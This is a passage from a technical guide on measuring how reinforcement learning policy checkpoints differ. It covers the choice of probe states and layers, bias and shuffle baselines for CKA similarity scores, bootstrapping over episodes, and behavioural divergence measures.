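*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) divides states into three groups. On-policy states are those the agent visits with probability above a small threshold. Off-policy states are ones that some other policy can reach but this agent rarely or never visits. Unreachable states are valid configurations of the environment that no policy can reach from the usual starting point. A state can be on-policy for one checkpoint and off-policy for another.

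States visited by the old policy are the natural choice for detecting forgetting. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated robot that had to complete four jobs in a row. Their starting policy could already do the last two, removing a bolt from a wall and pushing an object around a wall, but not the first two. While it learned the first two, it forgot the others. During that time it seldom reached the later jobs, so its own episodes would have contained little evidence of the forgetting. To track the change inside the network, Wołczyk and colleagues recorded successful episodes from the starting policy and ran them through the network at many points in fine-tuning.

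The states the new policy visits include those it reaches through new behavior, and they are mostly the states the agent will encounter in use. But the old network may never have trained on the newly reached states, as with the door in the earlier example. Its activations there can be more or less arbitrary, so a low similarity score is weak evidence that the agent has stopped doing something it used to do.

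One can also use states from both policies, as Yellapragada did for the reinforcement learning agents in the same thesis, gathering episodes from each policy and using all the states as inputs. This is a reasonable default, but pooling the two sets can inflate the score. Suppose each layer has one pattern that separates the old agent's states from the new agent's, and a second that varies within each set. If the first pattern is common to both networks and has three times the variance of the second, and the second patterns are uncorrelated between the networks, CKA is 9/10 on the pooled states but 0 within either set alone. It is therefore safer to score the two sets separately and report both numbers.

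A third policy can supply states that neither checkpoint reaches often. In the dungeon game NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues' starting policy rarely left the first level. To test deeper levels, they had AutoAscend, a rule-based program that plays the game well, play until it first entered the level being tested, then started their agents from there. They measured the agents' returns, but the same situations would work as probe states. Witty and colleagues list similar sources, such as states from human players or from the middle of another agent's episode, and note that people may play for novelty or entertainment instead of reward. States from a third party favour neither checkpoint, but they may be states that neither agent will ever reach.

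Random actions are an easier way to reach states slightly off the agent's usual path. The agent follows its policy for a while and then takes a few random steps. Witty and colleagues warn that these steps may end the episode or lead back to states the agent visits anyway.

In a very small environment, there is no need to select states. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, recorded activations for every state of a simulated maze. But including every state once gives them all equal weight, so a dead end the agent never enters counts as much as a corridor it uses in every episode.

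The last option is to alter the states. Witty and colleagues rebuilt the video game Amidar, in which the player scores by travelling along the lines of a grid, so they could edit it. Their agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. They filled in one line segment before the start, which left the agent at least as close to finishing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. No ordinary episode could have contained that starting state. Alterations need to be plausible, because nobody expects a policy to act sensibly on random pixels, so a change in its activations on them has no clear meaning.

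Ordinary states may not be a reliable substitute for altered ones. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether similarity measures computed on familiar inputs can predict how networks perform on unfamiliar ones. Sometimes the measures could, but on one set of networks none did significantly better than chance.

### Same observations, same histories

Both networks must receive the same probe states in the same order, whatever the source of those states. Mismatched rows in the activation matrices have affected at least one comparison of agents on the ProcGen games. The usual method is to record episodes once and feed the saved observations to each checkpoint, ignoring the actions it outputs.

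A recurrent network's activations depend on earlier observations as well as the current one, so both checkpoints should process each recorded episode from its first step, with each building up its own memory. Starting them mid-episode with an empty memory would put them in a condition that does not occur in normal use. Copying one network's memory into the other is worse, because training may have changed how the network encodes its memory. If the network also takes its previous action as an input, both checkpoints should receive the recorded action.

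Preprocessing can also distort a comparison. Many agents rescale each observation using a running average that they update during training and save with the weights. This rescaling is part of the policy, so each checkpoint should receive the same raw observation and rescale it with its own saved average. Both checkpoints should also receive the same random inputs, such as the noise from which some robot policies generate their movements.

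### Pi0: little change on familiar scenes, more on altered ones

Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, give the clearest example of how much the choice of states matters. They studied Pi0, a robot policy that joins a pretrained vision-language model to an "action expert", a module that generates movements. They trained it on ten tasks in sequence in each of the four suites of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, and saved a checkpoint after every task. Training used replay, with half of each batch drawn from stored frames of earlier tasks. Pi0 learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by maximising a reward, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning agents.

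Ruiz and colleagues measured forgetting as the average drop in a task's success rate between the checkpoint that had just learned it and all later checkpoints. Forgetting was very low on the original scenes, at 0.026 in one suite and slightly negative in the other three, where earlier tasks improved a little. They then repeated the tests on LIBERO-Plus, which keeps the tasks but changes the background, lighting, camera angle, object layout, robot's starting position or wording of the instruction, or adds sensor noise.

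| Suite | Forgetting, original scenes | Forgetting, altered scenes | Success on altered scenes just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.026 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Object | −0.005 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Goal | −0.017 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| LIBERO-10 | −0.036 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The figure for LIBERO-10 is only 0.16 because the policy initially succeeded on just 18 percent of altered scenes, which left little room for decline. In all four suites, most of the initial success under altered conditions disappeared, often after one or two further tasks.

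CKA showed a similar contrast. For each task, Ruiz and colleagues compared the checkpoint that had just learned it with the final one, at three points in the network. All three had drifted little on the original scenes. On altered scenes, the vision encoder was nearly as stable, with CKA differing by at most 0.02 from the original scenes. The combined vision-language features drifted slightly but consistently more on altered scenes. The action module had the largest gap between original and altered scenes, though the gap varied widely between tasks in the two harder suites. An engineer who used only the original scenes would have found high success and high similarity, and so no reason to suspect a problem.

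The size of the CKA gap is uncertain, as Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge. They fed the same recorded episodes to both checkpoints, but they recorded the original scenes with the final checkpoint and the altered scenes with the checkpoint that had just learned the task, because no single checkpoint produced enough successful episodes in both conditions. The two sets of probe states therefore differ in which policy produced them as well as in the alteration. They defend the comparison by noting that the vision encoder received the same frames and showed almost no gap. This helps, but the encoder may be less sensitive to both differences. They also advise caution about the action module, because they recorded it at the first of ten steps that turn noise into a movement, when its activations still contain much of the noise.

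The pattern of drift was similar for all seven alterations. Ruiz and colleagues compared the CKA scores of the vision-language features across all tasks and pairs of checkpoints, and found an average correlation between alterations of 0.64 to 0.84, depending on the suite. A few kinds of alteration may therefore be enough to show which tasks have drifted, but they would not show how badly the policy does, because that depends strongly on the alteration. In the Object suite, the success rate just after learning was 0.87 with altered lighting but 0.21 with a different starting position for the robot.

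Ruiz and colleagues also tested whether the network had lost information about the altered scenes. They used linear probes (unrelated to probe states), which are simple regressions on a layer's activations, to predict the positions of the robot's gripper and the object it was handling. Probes fitted and tested on the original scenes generally did best. The same probes applied to altered scenes did worst in 96.6 percent of cases for the gripper and 92.9 percent for the object, and were typically less accurate than guessing the average position. New probes fitted on the altered scenes recovered much of the accuracy.

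The information was therefore mostly still present, but a readout fitted to the original scenes could not use it. This may be why the policy failed. But the probes are only a substitute for Pi0's own readout, and Ruiz and colleagues did not intervene on the activations to test this explanation. They also studied one model with one random seed.

### Which layers to compare

Early layers tend to learn features that suit many tasks. Kornblith and colleagues found that classifiers trained on two different image collections had similar early layers, and that this similarity was much lower for untrained networks. *Insights on Visual Representations for Embodied Navigation Tasks* (2019) used PWCCA to compare agents trained on related navigation tasks and found that slight differences in the task had no measurable effect on the visual representation. A high score in an early layer is therefore weak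 evidence that the policy is unchanged. Early layers are more useful for checking the procedure. If the first layer scores very low after brief fine-tuning, the most likely cause is a mistake in the preprocessing or the pairing of rows.

Later layers are closer to the choice of action, and they also changed more when Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned their robot policy. The last hidden layer is usually the most relevant, because only one set of weights separates it from the logits. Yellapragada added a layer of eight units just before the final layer in agents that crossed small grids, to move the comparison closer to the output. The average rank correlation between CKA and policy divergence went from −0.72 to −0.78, where −1 would mean that higher similarity always went with lower divergence. The gain was modest, and many pairs of agents with the same CKA still differed in their policies.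 Even the last hidden layer leaves out the final weights, so the comparison should include the logits too.

If the actor (the policy network) and the critic are separate, the actor is the network to compare for questions about behaviour. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) measured what each one encodes in PPO agents trained on the Procgen games, using mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Compared with a shared representation, a separate actor's activations carried 23 percent more information about which action had led from one observation to the next, and a separate critic's carried 48 percent less. The critic's activations carried 35 percent more information than the shared representation about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's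 carried 20 percent less.

Garcin and colleagues explain the split with an imaginary assembly line on which an agent accepts or rejects parts. The most compact representation that still allows perfect decisions has two points, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The critic's representation must encode more, because the expected return also depends on factors such as how many parts are still to come. Its activations could therefore change considerably after training on longer assembly lines while every decision stayed the same. The critic is still worth tracking because it affects how the policy will change in later training.

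Many agents have a shared trunk, early layers that serve both actor and critic. In the maze studied by Halvagal and colleagues, the shared layers of a PPO agent gave similar activations to states with the same best action, but not to states in equivalent positions, which have the same value. A DQN with the same layers up to the output showed the reverse. This suggests that a PPO trunk reflects the policy more than the critic, at least in one maze where both agents learned to act optimally. In other agents, the balance may depend on how heavily training weights the critic's errors. If the actor has its own hidden layers after the trunk, comparing those too avoids having to guess how much the trunk reflects the policy.

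### Averaging and repeated frames

A transformer-based policy produces a vector of activations for every token, so one observation can yield hundreds of vectors. Averaging them into one row is convenient but can hide a change confined to a few tokens. If one of 50 vectors moves and the others stay the same, the average moves a fiftieth as far, and the squared distance is 2,500 times smaller.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* shows that this kind of averaging can remove information a policy needs. The study used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a limited set of features, and put the rebuilt activations back into robot policies as they ran. With π0.5, a successor to Pi0, averaging over the 50 action tokens cut the success rate from 89.9 to 3.3 percent, even though the measured reconstruction error was small. The average no longer distinguished approaching an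 object from handling it or finishing the task. Averaging made little difference to another policy, SmolVLA, so the safe choice is to keep tokens separate until a test shows that averaging is harmless. If that takes too much memory, one can average within groups, as Ruiz and colleagues did when they averaged the vision encoder's tokens for each camera separately and then joined the results.

Averaging over time has the same drawback. One row per episode would hide a change confined to the moment when a robot closes its gripper. Keeping a row for every time step avoids this but adds many near-duplicates, because neighbouring frames are nearly the same. For a simple process in which each frame has a correlation of 0.95 with the next, 1,000 frames estimate an average about as precisely as 26 independent ones. A set of 10,000 probe states from ten episodes may therefore be equivalent to far fewer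 independent samples.

Taking fewer frames from more episodes helps. For a comparison that assumed independent samples, Ruiz and colleagues took about one frame per second of simulated time, with a minimum of 6 and a maximum of 12 per episode. The maximum also stops long episodes from dominating, which matters when one checkpoint's episodes last longer than the other's. For their linear probes, they put all the frames from an episode in either the fitting set or the test set. Their CKA scores used more frames, one for every five actions, but they computed CKA within each scene before averaging. With limits of 220 to 520 steps per episode, each computation had at most about 44 to 104 rows, which is few for a wide layer and can inflate CKA.

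### A checklist for states and layers

- Write down which behaviour the comparison is about, and make sure that the probe states include situations where it matters.
- Record episodes from both checkpoints, and score the two sets separately before pooling them.
- Add plausible altered states, and states from a third policy if neither checkpoint reaches the situations of interest.
- Feed both networks the same raw observations in the same order, and run recurrent networks from the start of each episode.
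- Take a few well-spaced frames from many episodes, and report the number of episodes as well as the number of frames.
- Compare an early layer, the last hidden layer of the actor and the logits. Report the critic separately.
- Keep tokens and time steps separate, or check that averaging them leaves the result unchanged.

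## Deciding what counts as a low score

Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a policy and finds a CKA of 0.9 between the old and new versions of its last hidden layer. If the layer has 1,024 units and the engineer used only 100 probe states, two unrelated networks could score as high. If the checkpoints are a few updates apart in a stable run, 0.9 could be surprisingly low. To interpret the score, the engineer needs reference values, which are scores from the same measure, layer and states in known situations.

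| Reference value | How to obtain it | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled rows | Put one network's rows in random order and recompute the score, many times | The score of two layers with no relationship |
| Two halves of the probe states | Compute the before-and-after score on each half separately | How much the score depends on which states were recorded |
| Neighbouring checkpoints | Compare two checkpoints from a stable stretch of training | Ordinary drift |
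| Separate training seeds | Compare networks trained in the same way from different random starts | The gap between independent solutions |
| Untrained network | Compare the trained network with a random one of the same design | Similarity due to the inputs and the architecture |

### Why unrelated layers can score high

Linear CKA compares the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each diagonal entry pairs a state with itself, so it is positive whatever the networks compute. The other entries tend to be much smaller in a wide layer, and there are few of them when there are few states. The two tables are then similar mainly because both have large diagonals.

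Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with random numbers. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. No two matrices were related, but ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns. An approximation they cite gives expected scores of 0.07 at the low end and 0.71 at the high end. For two layers of p independent units each and n states, it simplifies to

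p / (p + n + 1).

With 1,024 units, this is 0.91 for 100 states and 0.09 for 10,000. Murphy and colleagues also compared image classifiers with recordings of people's brain activity. For the magnetoencephalography recordings, ordinary CKA was as high with shuffled rows as with the correct ones.

The remedy is to leave out the diagonal. CKA is a normalised version of a quantity called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Let K and L be the two tables with zeros on their diagonals, and let 1 be a column of n ones. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, give this unbiased estimate, which comes from earlier work by Song and colleagues:

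HSIC(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀKL1) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

Here tr(KL) is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the other two terms account for centring. Debiased CKA is HSIC(K, L) divided by the square root of HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L). It ranges from −1 to 1 and stayed near zero throughout the random-matrix test.

Some bias remains because the three HSIC terms are each unbiased but their ratio is not. Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They also study a squared distance, HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2HSIC(K, L), which has an unbiased estimator but depends on the overall scale of the activations. The correction also assumes independent states. Near-duplicate frames from one episode inflate the score much as the diagonal does, and removing the diagonal does not remove their entries. This is another reason to use well-spaced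 frames.

Recording only some of a layer's units, by contrast, lowers both CKA and CCA, because the layer's weaker principal directions blur into one another in a small sample of units (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025, *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*). *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) traces a bias to CKA's denominator, which compares each unit with itself, and notes that the correction for few inputs doesn't remove it. Neuroscientists can record only a fraction of a brain's neurons, but all of a policy network's units are available, so it is better to use every unit and, if memory is short, to add up the matrix products in batches.

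### Shuffled rows

Shuffling estimates the score expected by chance for any measure, including those with no debiased version. We keep X fixed, put the rows of Y in random order and recompute the score. Each unit keeps the same set of activations, but the two networks' rows no longer correspond. Gröger and colleagues calculate a p-value by counting the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, adding 1, and dividing by the number of shuffles plus 1. With 199 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.005.

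Gröger and colleagues set zero at a high quantile of the scores from shuffled data, then rescale so that a perfect match still scores 1. If that quantile were a score of 0.5, a raw score of 0.9 would become (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. When they applied this correction to vision and language models, the apparent convergence of larger models largely disappeared for measures such as CKA, although the models still agreed on which inputs were close neighbours.

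When a search over layers reports the highest similarity score, that score is partly high by chance, so Gröger and colleagues apply the same search to every shuffle. Chance also affects the lowest score, which matters to an engineer who reports only the layer that changed most. A fair reference for that score is the lowest layer score between two neighbouring checkpoints.

For linear CKA, the average over all shuffles has an exact formula, given by Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*:

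√(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1).

PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions along which a layer's activations vary. If the layer's principal directions have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

A layer with ten directions of equal variance has a participation ratio of 10, and a layer with one dominant direction has a ratio close to 1. CKA weights patterns by their variances, and the squared overlap between a pattern in X and a pattern in Y averages 1/(n − 1) after a random shuffle. Together, these give the formula for the shuffled score.

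In the four-state example, the participation ratio is 1.02 for X and 1.47 for Z, the network with the overstated change. The average shuffled score is √(1.02 × 1.47) / 3, or 0.41. The actual score was 0.25, so two networks with identical policies scored lower than they would on average if their states were paired at random.

The floor is usually much lower with more states. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* compared layers 5 and 11 of the module that generates movements in the robot policy π0.5, and found a CKA of 0.79 with matched rows and 0.02 with shuffled ones. The two layers clearly respond in related ways to the same moments, but they belong to a single network, so 0.79 doesn't indicate what two checkpoints should score. Almost any two checkpoints from one run would score above the 0.02 floor, including many pairs with different policies.

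### A ProcGen comparison with no valid pairing

A comparison can also pass the shuffle test and still not measure what it was meant to. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight ProcGen games and tested them on 100 held-out levels. Each agent's image encoder was either IMPALA, a standard convolutional network, or FPN, which also combines features from several scales. One diagnostic was meant to show how specific each encoder's representation was to its training levels. It computed CKA between a network's activations on 1,024 observations from training levels and its activations on 1,024 observations from held-out levels.

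Row i held one screen in the first matrix and a different screen in the second, so the rows were not validly paired. Keshari concludes that the comparison did not measure how specific the representation was to the training levels. The scores were still between 13 and 86 standard deviations above the shuffled average.

Keshari found the reason by comparing training levels with other observations from training levels. These are the results for the game Fruitbot, with 512 observations on each side:

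| Comparison | IMPALA | FPN |
|---|---|---|
| Training and held-out levels, time steps matched | 0.259 | 0.081 |
| Training and training levels, time steps matched | 0.251 | 0.097 |
| Training and held-out levels, one side shuffled | 0.040 | 0.015 |
| Training and training levels, one side shuffled | 0.039 | 0.014 |

Switching from held-out to training levels changed the scores little, while shuffling the rows cut them by a factor of 5.6 to 7.0. Without shuffling, row i came from the same time step of an episode on both sides of the comparison. Screens from the same time step presumably have something in common, such as how far the player has travelled, so the score depended on the time step rather than the type of level.

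The same diagnostic gave a misleading contrast between the encoders. On Fruitbot, IMPALA's raw score was 0.144 and FPN's was 0.042, a ratio of 3.44. But IMPALA's activations had a participation ratio of 22.6, against 7.4 for FPN, which gave IMPALA a higher shuffled score too. When Keshari divided each raw score by its shuffled average, the ratio between the encoders fell to 1.14. For the three training seeds, it was 1.18, 0.95 and 1.48, so one seed reversed the order of the encoders. In another game, Heist, changing only the arrangement in which the observations were collected altered the score by a factor of 4.6 for IMPALA and 6.3 for FPN. The paper's main findings, on how sampled and greedy actions affect an agent's measured return, don't depend on this diagnostic.

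Two checkpoints that receive the same probe states have validly paired rows, but shared timing can still raise their similarity score. If both layers encoded only how long the episode had lasted, they would score far above an ordinary shuffle. A stricter control swaps rows only between episodes and keeps each row at its original time step, so any similarity above the control's score must come from more than timing.

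### Two halves and neighbouring checkpoints

The valid method is to compute the before-and-after score separately on each half of the probe states, assigning whole episodes to one half or the other. If the halves give 0.90 and 0.82, a difference of 0.05 between two layers' scores means little. Comparing activations on one half with activations on the other would repeat the mistake described above.

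Splitting the states also helps detect bias. By the approximation above, unrelated layers of 512 independent units score 0.34 with 1,000 states and 0.51 with 500. If ordinary CKA is clearly higher on both halves than on the full set, there are probably too few states.

When comparing two checkpoints, the most useful reference is often the amount of drift when nothing of interest has happened, since weights keep changing during training even when the return is flat. *VLA-Trace* (2026) computes the similarity between a robot policy's layers at different stages of training, which it calls "checkpoint drift CKA", separately for visual, text and combined features. The same calculation on a stable run gives the reference value. The stable interval should have the same learning rate and number of updates as the interval being tested, because drift tends to accumulate.

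A more direct control is to train two copies of the old checkpoint for the same number of updates, one on the new task and one on the old task. Suppose the copy trained on the new task has a CKA of 0.90 with the old checkpoint. If the other copy scores 0.97, the new task probably caused most of the change, though repeating both runs would help check this. If the other copy also scores 0.90, the score gives no evidence that the new task had any effect beyond that of further training.

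### Training seeds and untrained networks

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) studied whether a network trained with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) changes its features or mostly reuses them when it adapts to a new task. MAML trains a network to adapt in a few gradient steps from a handful of examples. They compared networks before and after adaptation, and also across seeds. On an image classification task, CCA similarity before and after adaptation was above 0.9 in the convolutional layers and below 0.5 in the final layer.

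They also compared MAML networks with other networks, averaging over the first three convolutional layers:

| Compared with a MAML network | CCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| MAML network from another seed | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Standard classifier trained on all classes | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Untrained network | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Network trained on all tasks at once | 0.28 | 0.65 |

A CCA score above 0.9, compared with 0.51 between seeds, suggests that adaptation changed the features far less than a new random start would. CKA's useful range can be narrow. In the table, the scores for a network that had learned the same tasks and one that had learned nothing differed by only 0.11. Without the reference value, a reader might take 0.72 as evidence of similar learning. One of the trained networks scored lower than an untrained one, so an untrained network's score isn't a lower bound.

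Raghu and colleagues also combined the two comparisons by measuring the similarity of networks from two seeds before adaptation and again after one or both had adapted. The CCA scores hardly changed. The CKA scores were more scattered, but those from before and after adaptation were still strongly correlated. This supports the idea that the features stayed the same but doesn't prove it, because a network can change considerably and remain just as similar to another network. Freezing layers gave more direct evidence. With five examples per class, accuracy fell only from 63.1 to 61.0 percent when all the convolutional layers were frozen. Raghu and colleagues also trained reinforcement learning agents, but they ran the similarity tests only on image classifiers.

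### When two seeds learn different policies

Seed-to-seed scores are harder to interpret for agents than for classifiers. Two good classifiers agree on most test images, so a low score between them mainly reflects different ways of computing similar outputs. But agents can earn the same return with quite different policies, in which case the score mixes differences in representation and behaviour. A fine-tuned policy that scores above this reference may therefore only be closer to the original than an entirely different policy would be.

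In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, players see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on shared conventions. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trained ten agents from different seeds with a standard form of PPO, and their scores fell drastically when they played with partners from other seeds. But *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired driving agents from five seeds and found that they did about as well together as with copies of themselves. Their policies were compatible, though they could still have differed.

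It helps to measure the policy divergence between seeds on the same probe states and to use only pairs with similar policies as a reference. If no pair has similar policies, an engineer can train several new networks, from different random starts, to imitate the old agent's action probabilities. If they imitate it closely, differences between their representations have little to do with behaviour.

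The ratio of a score to its seed-to-seed value can rise because the seed-to-seed value fell. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) describes a similar problem in networks trained to make neural representations from different subjects more alike. Measured agreement fell from 0.153 to 0.135, but its estimated ceiling fell further, so the gap between them narrowed by 0.057. Any ratio should therefore appear alongside the raw score and the seed-to-seed value.

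### Resampling episodes instead of frames

A score also needs an interval that reflects the limited number of episodes behind it. The usual method is the bootstrap, which recomputes the score on many random resamples of the data. Resampling individual frames would make the interval too narrow, because frames from one episode are correlated. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to resample the cluster and never the row. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) applies it to agents by resampling whole trajectories 1,000 times. For two checkpoints, the procedure is:

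1. Feed the same recorded episodes to both checkpoints, and keep the two networks' rows for each episode together.
2. Draw episodes at random with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
3. Compute the score on all the frames in that draw.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, along with the number of episodes.

To compare a fine-tuned checkpoint with a reference value, one can compute both scores on each draw and report an interval for their difference.

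Bootstrapping episodes tends to make CKA scores too high, because a draw can contain the same episode twice. The duplicates create pairs of identical states off the diagonal, which the debiased formula does not remove. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) checks its own statistics for bootstrap bias by comparing the average of the resamples with the original estimate. If this check shows a clear difference for CKA, leaving out one episode at a time is a safer way to estimate the uncertainty, because it creates no duplicates.

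The bootstrap can also fail when two checkpoints are almost identical. Xiong and colleagues warn that it is unreliable for their distance measure when the true value is at or near zero. The interval can also understate the uncertainty when there are few independent samples. Keshari cautions about this for six training runs, and the same applies to six episodes.

Resampling episodes gives an interval for one pair of checkpoints. A claim about a training method needs several runs, and the bootstrap should then resample whole runs. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), which compared image classifiers, kept the two networks from each seed together in each of its 10,000 resamples. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* attributes 57 to 69 percent of the variance in its representational measures to the choice of seed.

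## Measuring how far behaviour has changed

A low similarity score, even a well-calibrated one, does not show whether the agent now acts differently. That requires a measure of behaviour, and behavioural measures disagree with each other as much as similarity measures do. One test case is the agent that went from never opening a door to opening it with probability 0.01 at each step. Suppose that its other actions keep their relative probabilities, episodes last 100 steps, and the agent never returns after leaving the room. The action measures below use the old agent's states, which are all in the first room.

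| Measure | Old agent compared with new agent |
|---|---|
| Difference in return | Anything from 0 to 63 percent of the possible range |
| Share of states where the preferred action differs | 0 |
| Total variation between action probabilities | 0.01 |
| KL divergence, old to new | 0.01 |
| KL divergence, new to old | Infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.0035 |
| Total variation between visited states, counted by room | 0.37 |
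| Chance that an episode contains a disagreement | 0.63 |

All of these numbers are correct. They differ because each measure has its own definition of a change.

### Difference in return

Return is the only measure in the table that depends on the reward. Measuring it only requires running each checkpoint and averaging its returns, without inspecting the network. But it is noisy, and agents with equal returns can follow different strategies.

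Both checkpoints should face the same starting conditions. ProcGen picks its test levels at random unless the user fixes the seed, and Keshari found that the choice of levels alone could change a conclusion. In the game Heist, the p-value for the difference in held-out return between two kinds of agent ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across three draws of levels with the same networks.

Return also needs a reference value. Keshari's Heist agents scored 2.88 on held-out levels after 8 million training steps, while an agent pressing buttons at random scored 3.15. If two checkpoints both score about as well as random play, equal returns are little evidence that they act alike.

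### Differences in action probabilities

The simplest action measure is the share of probe states where the two policies prefer different actions. A finer one is total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. In one state it is

TV = ½ Σ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|, summed over the actions,

which runs from 0 to 1. If both agents always take their preferred action, TV is 1 in states where the preference differs and 0 elsewhere, so its average is the share of changed states.

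Counting the actions on which two policies differ treats every mismatch as equally serious, which suits some actions better than others. *RevengeBench* (2026), which compares game-playing policies, counts any wrong direction in a snake game as a complete mismatch, because no direction is "almost right". It uses a graded distance for the size of a raise in poker or the turn rate of a simulated tank.

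KL divergence compares probabilities by their ratio:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)).

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. KL from the old policy to the new one is large when the new agent has almost stopped doing something the old agent did, so it suits a test for forgetting. KL from new to old is large when the new agent does something the old one almost never did. For the door agent it is infinite, because the old probability was exactly 0. A softmax never gives an exact 0, but if the old probability had been one in a million, KL from new to old would still be 0.08, about eight times the value in the other direction. Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL from each policy to the midpoint between them, so it is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

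KL also depends heavily on how decisive the policies are. When the agent has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "left", "right" and "wait", swapping the first two changes its preferred action from "left" to "right" and gives a KL divergence of 0.42. The same swap also changes the preferred action if all the logits are ten times smaller or ten times larger, but the KL divergence is 0.0035 in the first case and about 10 in the second.

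A low KL divergence between two policies can simply mean that both are close to random. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) uses this deliberately. It studies agents that choose actions with a softmax over estimated returns divided by a temperature, where a higher temperature makes the choice more random. It proves that if two agents' estimates never differ by more than κ times the temperature, the KL divergence between their policies is at most 2κ. On 18 control tasks, raising the temperature where estimates were uncertain cut the divergence between separately trained agents by up to two orders of magnitude without hurting performance. As Hussing and colleagues note, an algorithm that always produced the same constant policy would be perfectly consistent, so the divergence should be reported alongside the return.

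For continuous actions, most policies output a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For one action dimension, the KL divergence from policy 1 to policy 2 is

KL = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / (2σ₂²) − ½.

If the noise is independent across action dimensions, the total KL is the sum of the KLs for each dimension. When σ is the same in both policies, the formula for each dimension simplifies to (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²). A shift of 0.1 in a joint's mean torque then gives a KL of 0.02 if σ is 0.5, but 2 if σ is 0.05. Under the full formula, KL is also above zero when only the noise changes, which activations may not reflect. If training doubles σ and leaves the mean unchanged, the KL from old to new is 0.32 per dimension.

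Policies can move similar distances from their starting point and still perform differently. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on several different rewards and measured each one's KL divergence from the initial policy. These policies turn noise into a movement in five steps, each with Gaussian noise of fixed size, so computing the divergence requires only the squared shifts in the mean at each step. The policies ended at similar distances from the initial policy but had different outcomes.

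These divergences are all averages over states, so the choice of states matters, as it did for activations. Hussing and colleagues average over the states that the trained policies visit. When comparing two checkpoints, it is again safer to report a separate average over each one's states.

### One checkpoint, two policies

A checkpoint stores action probabilities, and there are two common ways to turn them into actions. The agent can sample, as it usually does in training, or it can always take the most probable action. Keshari ran the same ProcGen checkpoints both ways on the same held-out levels. These are average returns over six training runs per game:

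| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |

In Miner, sampling actions from the policy gave five times the return of random play, while always taking the most probable action did worse than random play in all six runs. In Fruitbot, taking the most probable action gave higher returns than sampling in every run. Starpilot's agents had the most concentrated action probabilities, and the small difference in return between the two methods was within the noise.

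Keshari suggests that when a policy gives several actions similar probabilities, the most probable one may be arbitrary in many states. An agent that always takes that action can repeat a failing move forever, whereas random choices would eventually free it. Another possible explanation is vote-splitting. If three buttons all move the player left, the probability of going left is split between them, and a button for a less probable move can have the highest probability. To test this, Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before choosing. This changed the chosen move on 38 percent of steps in Miner, but the return was 0.47, still below that of random play. Vote-splitting is therefore probably not the main cause, although the method for finding equivalent buttons was imperfect. The agents also had much less training than is standard for ProcGen, and longer training may lead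 some policies to favour one action more strongly.

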